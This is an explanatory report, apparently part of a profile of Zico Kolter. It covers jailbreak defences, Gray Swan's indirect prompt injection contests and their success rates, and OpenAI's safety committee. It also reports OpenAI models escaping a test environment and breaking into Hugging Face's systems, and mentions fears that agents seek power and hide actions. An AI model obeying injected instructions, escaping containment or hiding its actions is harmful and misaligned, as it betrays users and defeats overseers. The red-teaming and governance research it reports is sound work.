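Adversarial training had the same weakness here as with images. It gave Mistral the best protection against GCG, but another automatic attack still succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers also worked on a model that takes images as input, cutting compliance with harmful requests by 84% under a PGD attack on the image.

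With circuit breakers, Llama 3 refused 6.2% of a sample of ordinary user conversations, up from 2.2%, a drawback not reflected in the benchmark scores. Protection was also weaker for kinds of harm unlike those in the training data, and the tests covered only single exchanges. The method doesn't help an ordinary image classifier, because a wrong label such as "dog" is not harmful in itself, so the training has nothing to block.

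Later attacks weakened some of these defences, and in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) judged that the original claims may have overstated robustness.

### Safety from the start of training

The GCG paper ended its comparison with computer vision by calling for alternatives to "repair", meaning attempts to make a model safe after it has learned to produce harmful text. At Locus Lab, Maini, Goyal and colleagues took up this suggestion in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They changed the web text from which a model first learns and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the result.

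The researchers first scored the text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers or the history involved. The researchers turned the worst passages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and says why, and then turned these dialogues into articles of moral instruction. Finally, they scattered a special warning tag through the remaining harmful text. When the finished model writes, the software can look one step ahead and drop continuations that make the tag likely.

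After conventional safety training, every version of the model complied with almost no harmful requests, including the version trained on unaltered web text. The researchers then trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. After this, the model trained on unaltered web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the safety-pretrained model.

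They repeated this test while adding one measure at a time. Training on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, probably because the model had never encountered harmful material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten passages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral instruction lowered it to 20.0%. The tags accounted for the rest of the improvement. Introducing them only after pretraining left the rate at about 30%, which supports the researchers' view that early training matters.

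These figures come from a small model and measure how often it complied with requests from AdvBench and three similar collections. That is a milder test than searching for attacks tailored to the model. Performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The paper reports a modest increase in needless refusals in one place and no apparent increase in another.

Other developers have explored the same stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the usual data, without necessarily filtering the rest, and reports that this complements later safety training with little loss of ability. Commercial practice can be more limited. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data of its open model Beam, but put off filtering for specific kinds of harm until future models.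 Most of Beam's safety training came after pretraining.

### Gray Swan and its public competitions

Kolter co-founded the security company Gray Swan AI with Fredrikson and Zou. The circuit-breaker paper had several co-authors who worked there and so had a commercial interest in the defence it reported on. Gray Swan runs an online arena where members of the public compete for prizes by attacking AI models whose names are hidden.

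Its larger competitions have concentrated on agents, which can read email, run code or make purchases. Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The user is usually the victim of this kind of attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute described the first big contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, and every model failed at least once on every type of violation tested. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Larger and more capable models were not consistently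 safer.

A later contest covered only indirect injection. Success was harder because, in nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything was wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

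About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the tasks and models were too different for this to show a trend. The 2026 rates also don't predict how often real attacks will work, because participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker usually wouldn't have this information. The study also had close ties to companies whose models it tested. Its co-authors included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Kolter, a senior author, sits on OpenAI's board.

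The contest produced a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, which Gray Swan planned to update through further rounds. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted results on the IPI (indirect prompt injection) benchmark for that summer's models. The results are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
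|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark. Developers' scores now differ widely, and the best are low enough that a casual attacker would usually fail.

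Persistence still helps an attacker. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but 20.0% of attackers succeeded when they had 15 attempts. An older Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, measured more attempts. Against Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 4.7% for one strong attack to 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate for a hundred would have been about 99%, so some attacks must have been much less likely to succeed than others. The older figures come from a different test and can't be compared directly with those for 2026.

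All of these numbers measure empirical robustness, since no one has a certificate for a chatbot like those that randomized smoothing gives for an image. Schneier believes that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, though he sees rapid progress in specific cases. After a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in June that training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

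## What power does Kolter hold over OpenAI's releases, and how has it been used?

No developer can prove that a chatbot is safe, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a model is released. At OpenAI, managers make that judgement first, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which Kolter chairs, can overrule them. The committee holds this power collectively, and the chair's own legal privileges are limited to attending meetings and receiving information.

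### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 as an advisory body, with 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Kolter joined the board and the committee on 8 August 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) listed the other members as chief executive Sam Altman, four more directors and some of the company's technical experts.

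Critics had complained that the committee was mostly OpenAI's own staff. The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024) suggested that Kolter's appointment should offset this criticism, and noted that he was the only AI researcher on the board. In the same week, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also sat on the committee, left for Anthropic.

The committee gained more authority on 16 September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

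Company leaders would now brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI restated this power in a February 2025 update on its voluntary safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

According to the September 2024 announcement, an early SSC review covered the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for launch, along with the results of the safety evaluations. The announcement doesn't say that the committee approved the release.

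### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its business, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI changed it after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Both then agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

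Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors and the members of the SSC may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity when they make safety decisions. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, although directors of a public benefit corporation normally would.

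Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC inside the Foundation, outside the company it oversees. The Foundation and the company therefore had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including its processes and practices for developing and deploying models. OpenAI agreed to give the contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

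Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as a non-voting observer. The chair also receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on safety and security. The paragraph names Kolter as chair at the time of the reorganization.

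Paragraph 11 lets the committee require additional safeguards or stop a release altogether, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's main thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, so the committee could hold back a model that had passed every test in the framework. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing this authority, and disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

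Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year of the reorganization, at least one "current" Foundation director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board.

Delaware's terms are almost the same. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the mission-only rule, the power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow, and the chair's observer rights. It also says that at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, will not serve on the company's board, but it omits the word "current", a difference that became relevant when the Foundation appointed a new director in 2026.

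Kolter said soon afterwards that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The main change was that OpenAI now owed these commitments to two state governments. Previously, its board had set the committee's powers.

### Kolter's public statements

Describing the job to the Associated Press in November 2025, Kolter said, "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). One of his examples was an AI agent that reads malicious text on the internet and accidentally leaks data, the kind of attack that Gray Swan's competitions test. He also mentioned the security of model weights.

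He thought some risks had no real equivalent in traditional security, such as models that make malicious users much more capable of designing bioweapons or carrying out cyberattacks. He also included chatbots' effects on people's mental health among the risks. OpenAI was then facing a lawsuit from California parents whose teenage son had killed himself after long interactions with ChatGPT.

Kolter said that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated "the explosion of capabilities, the explosion of risks". His list suggests he interprets the committee's remit broadly. But his interview remarks don't establish what counts as "safety and security" under the contract with the company, and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation.

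Kolter confirmed that the SSC could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

Kolter gave a partial answer six months later as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought over its move towards a more conventional for-profit structure. In the trial transcript of 12 May 2026, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed a model on many other occasions by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

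This is the clearest public evidence that the SSC does more than receive briefings, but it comes from the committee's own chair, and the quoted passage doesn't identify the models, dates or concerns. The two formal requests could have come before or after the November interview. Both were requests for delay, a milder step than refusing a release.

### Criticism after the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed or faced reports of break-ins by their models during testing, but Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. In September, it argued that the incident was foreseeable because OpenAI employees had already noticed related problems, and it asked what the SSC had known.

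The campaign Not For Private Gain considers the 2025 reorganization a major loss for the public. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, who co-wrote the campaign's report, had told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, the report found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to oversee the company. The SSC's members all serve part-time. The Foundation had announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, but they were for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive.

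The report also quotes testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation differently from how the agreements describe it. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers, and an organization can supervise safety work without doing the research itself.

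Another complaint concerns secrecy. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority, or its agreement to supply the Foundation with staff and resources. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier problems, or whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract. The report called on OpenAI to answer these questions in its first annual account of progress towards its mission, which was due soon.

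The missing contract matters especially for judging the SSC's role in the Hugging Face incident. The models escaped during training and testing, so a power to stop their release would not have helped. Paragraph 9 extends the committee's oversight to model development, but only the contract can show which internal decisions need its approval.

Not For Private Gain also criticized the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, before the reorganization. The framework specifies no safeguards for models that reach its "critical" level of capability, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model got that far. By September 2026 OpenAI had designated its forthcoming Astra model as critical in cyber capabilities but still had not updated the framework. Without written safeguards, the company and the SSC have to rely more on their own judgement.

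The report rated OpenAI's compliance with each commitment. The table shows the ratings most relevant to the SSC.

| Paragraph | Commitment | Rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | The SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board and observes the company's | Presumed compliant |
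| 11 | The SSC can halt releases | Compliant |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | To be determined |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that nothing public contradicts the commitment. The firmer rating for paragraph 11 rests on Kolter's testimony.

OpenAI had already responded to some of these concerns. In July it said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and a coming update to the Preparedness Framework, and said it was slowing its model training in the meantime. Some work on Astra stayed on hold until it met stricter security requirements. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for this, but argued that a framework meant to prevent serious incidents should not be revised only after one occurs.

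### Kolter's interest in Gray Swan

The same report found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs Poe, a major OpenAI customer. Kolter was not among the six, although he co-founded Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models.

OpenAI disclosed Kolter's advisory post at Gray Swan when it announced in 2024 that he was joining its board. In that announcement, OpenAI did not mention any financial stake or say whether he would withdraw from decisions that affected Gray Swan.

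Kolter could face a conflict of interest if the SSC demanded more outside testing or stronger defences against attack, because a security company like Gray Swan might profit from that work. Gray Swan might also hesitate to publish embarrassing results about OpenAI if it wanted the company's business. These possible conflicts don't show that his interest has influenced a decision. His work on attacks is also much of the reason OpenAI wanted him on the board.

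The California memorandum's requirement for a majority of independent directors applies only to the company's board, where Kolter has no seat. The memorandum also requires conflict-of-interest policies for OpenAI as a whole. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not disclosed the details of these policies, so outsiders can't check which rules apply to Kolter's work for Gray Swan.

### Paul Christiano and the second seat

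On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he worked on training models with human feedback, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Foundation said he would recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

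Christiano is more openly alarmed than Kolter was in his 2025 interview. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not based on a precise model.

His main concern is that AI could soon automate AI research. Each improvement would produce better automated researchers, and progress might outpace efforts to make the systems safe. He also worries that training agents to maximize reward could lead them to seek power and hide their actions. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices,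 and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

The Foundation announced that Christiano is a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, and he wrote only of joining the nonprofit's board. These first-hand accounts are more reliable than Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, which reported that he was joining both boards.

If they are right, his appointment meets the requirement as Delaware describes it, because he and Kolter are two Foundation directors without seats on the company's board. It also came before the late October deadline. His observer role shouldn't disqualify him, since Kolter has the same kind of access under the agreements and still counts as a director of the Foundation alone.

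California's wording leaves some doubt about whether Christiano qualifies. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board. If it means someone who is a director when the year ends, he qualifies. The second reading seems more likely, because it serves the purpose of having more directors who answer only to the Foundation. Not For Private Gain's report, written before his appointment, left the word "current" out of its summary of the requirement. The Foundation linked his appointment to the 2025 commitments in general but didn't say whether it fulfilled this one.

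### The October letter and the November measures

Soon after Christiano's appointment, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 8 October the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside safety organizations.

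The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. It also urged the company to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside experts. These requests bear directly on the SSC's work because its part-time directors depend heavily on what other people tell them, and would learn less if employees stopped raising problems.

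OpenAI disputes the employees' account, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to the incident or to communication with METR, the outside research organization that helped investigate it.

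Korbak said OpenAI told him in person that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence behind OpenAI's decision.

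OpenAI introduced two measures in November that bear on these concerns. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A week later, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside organizations that would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems of OpenAI's models. The protocols for these assessments cover secure work on OpenAI's premises, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. If the findings reach the SSC, its members will have a source of information besides the company's managers.

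The dismissed employees had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. METR's inclusion shows that the work has continued, but the concern about access remains. Altman had promised independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the pilot appeared to be much more restrictive.
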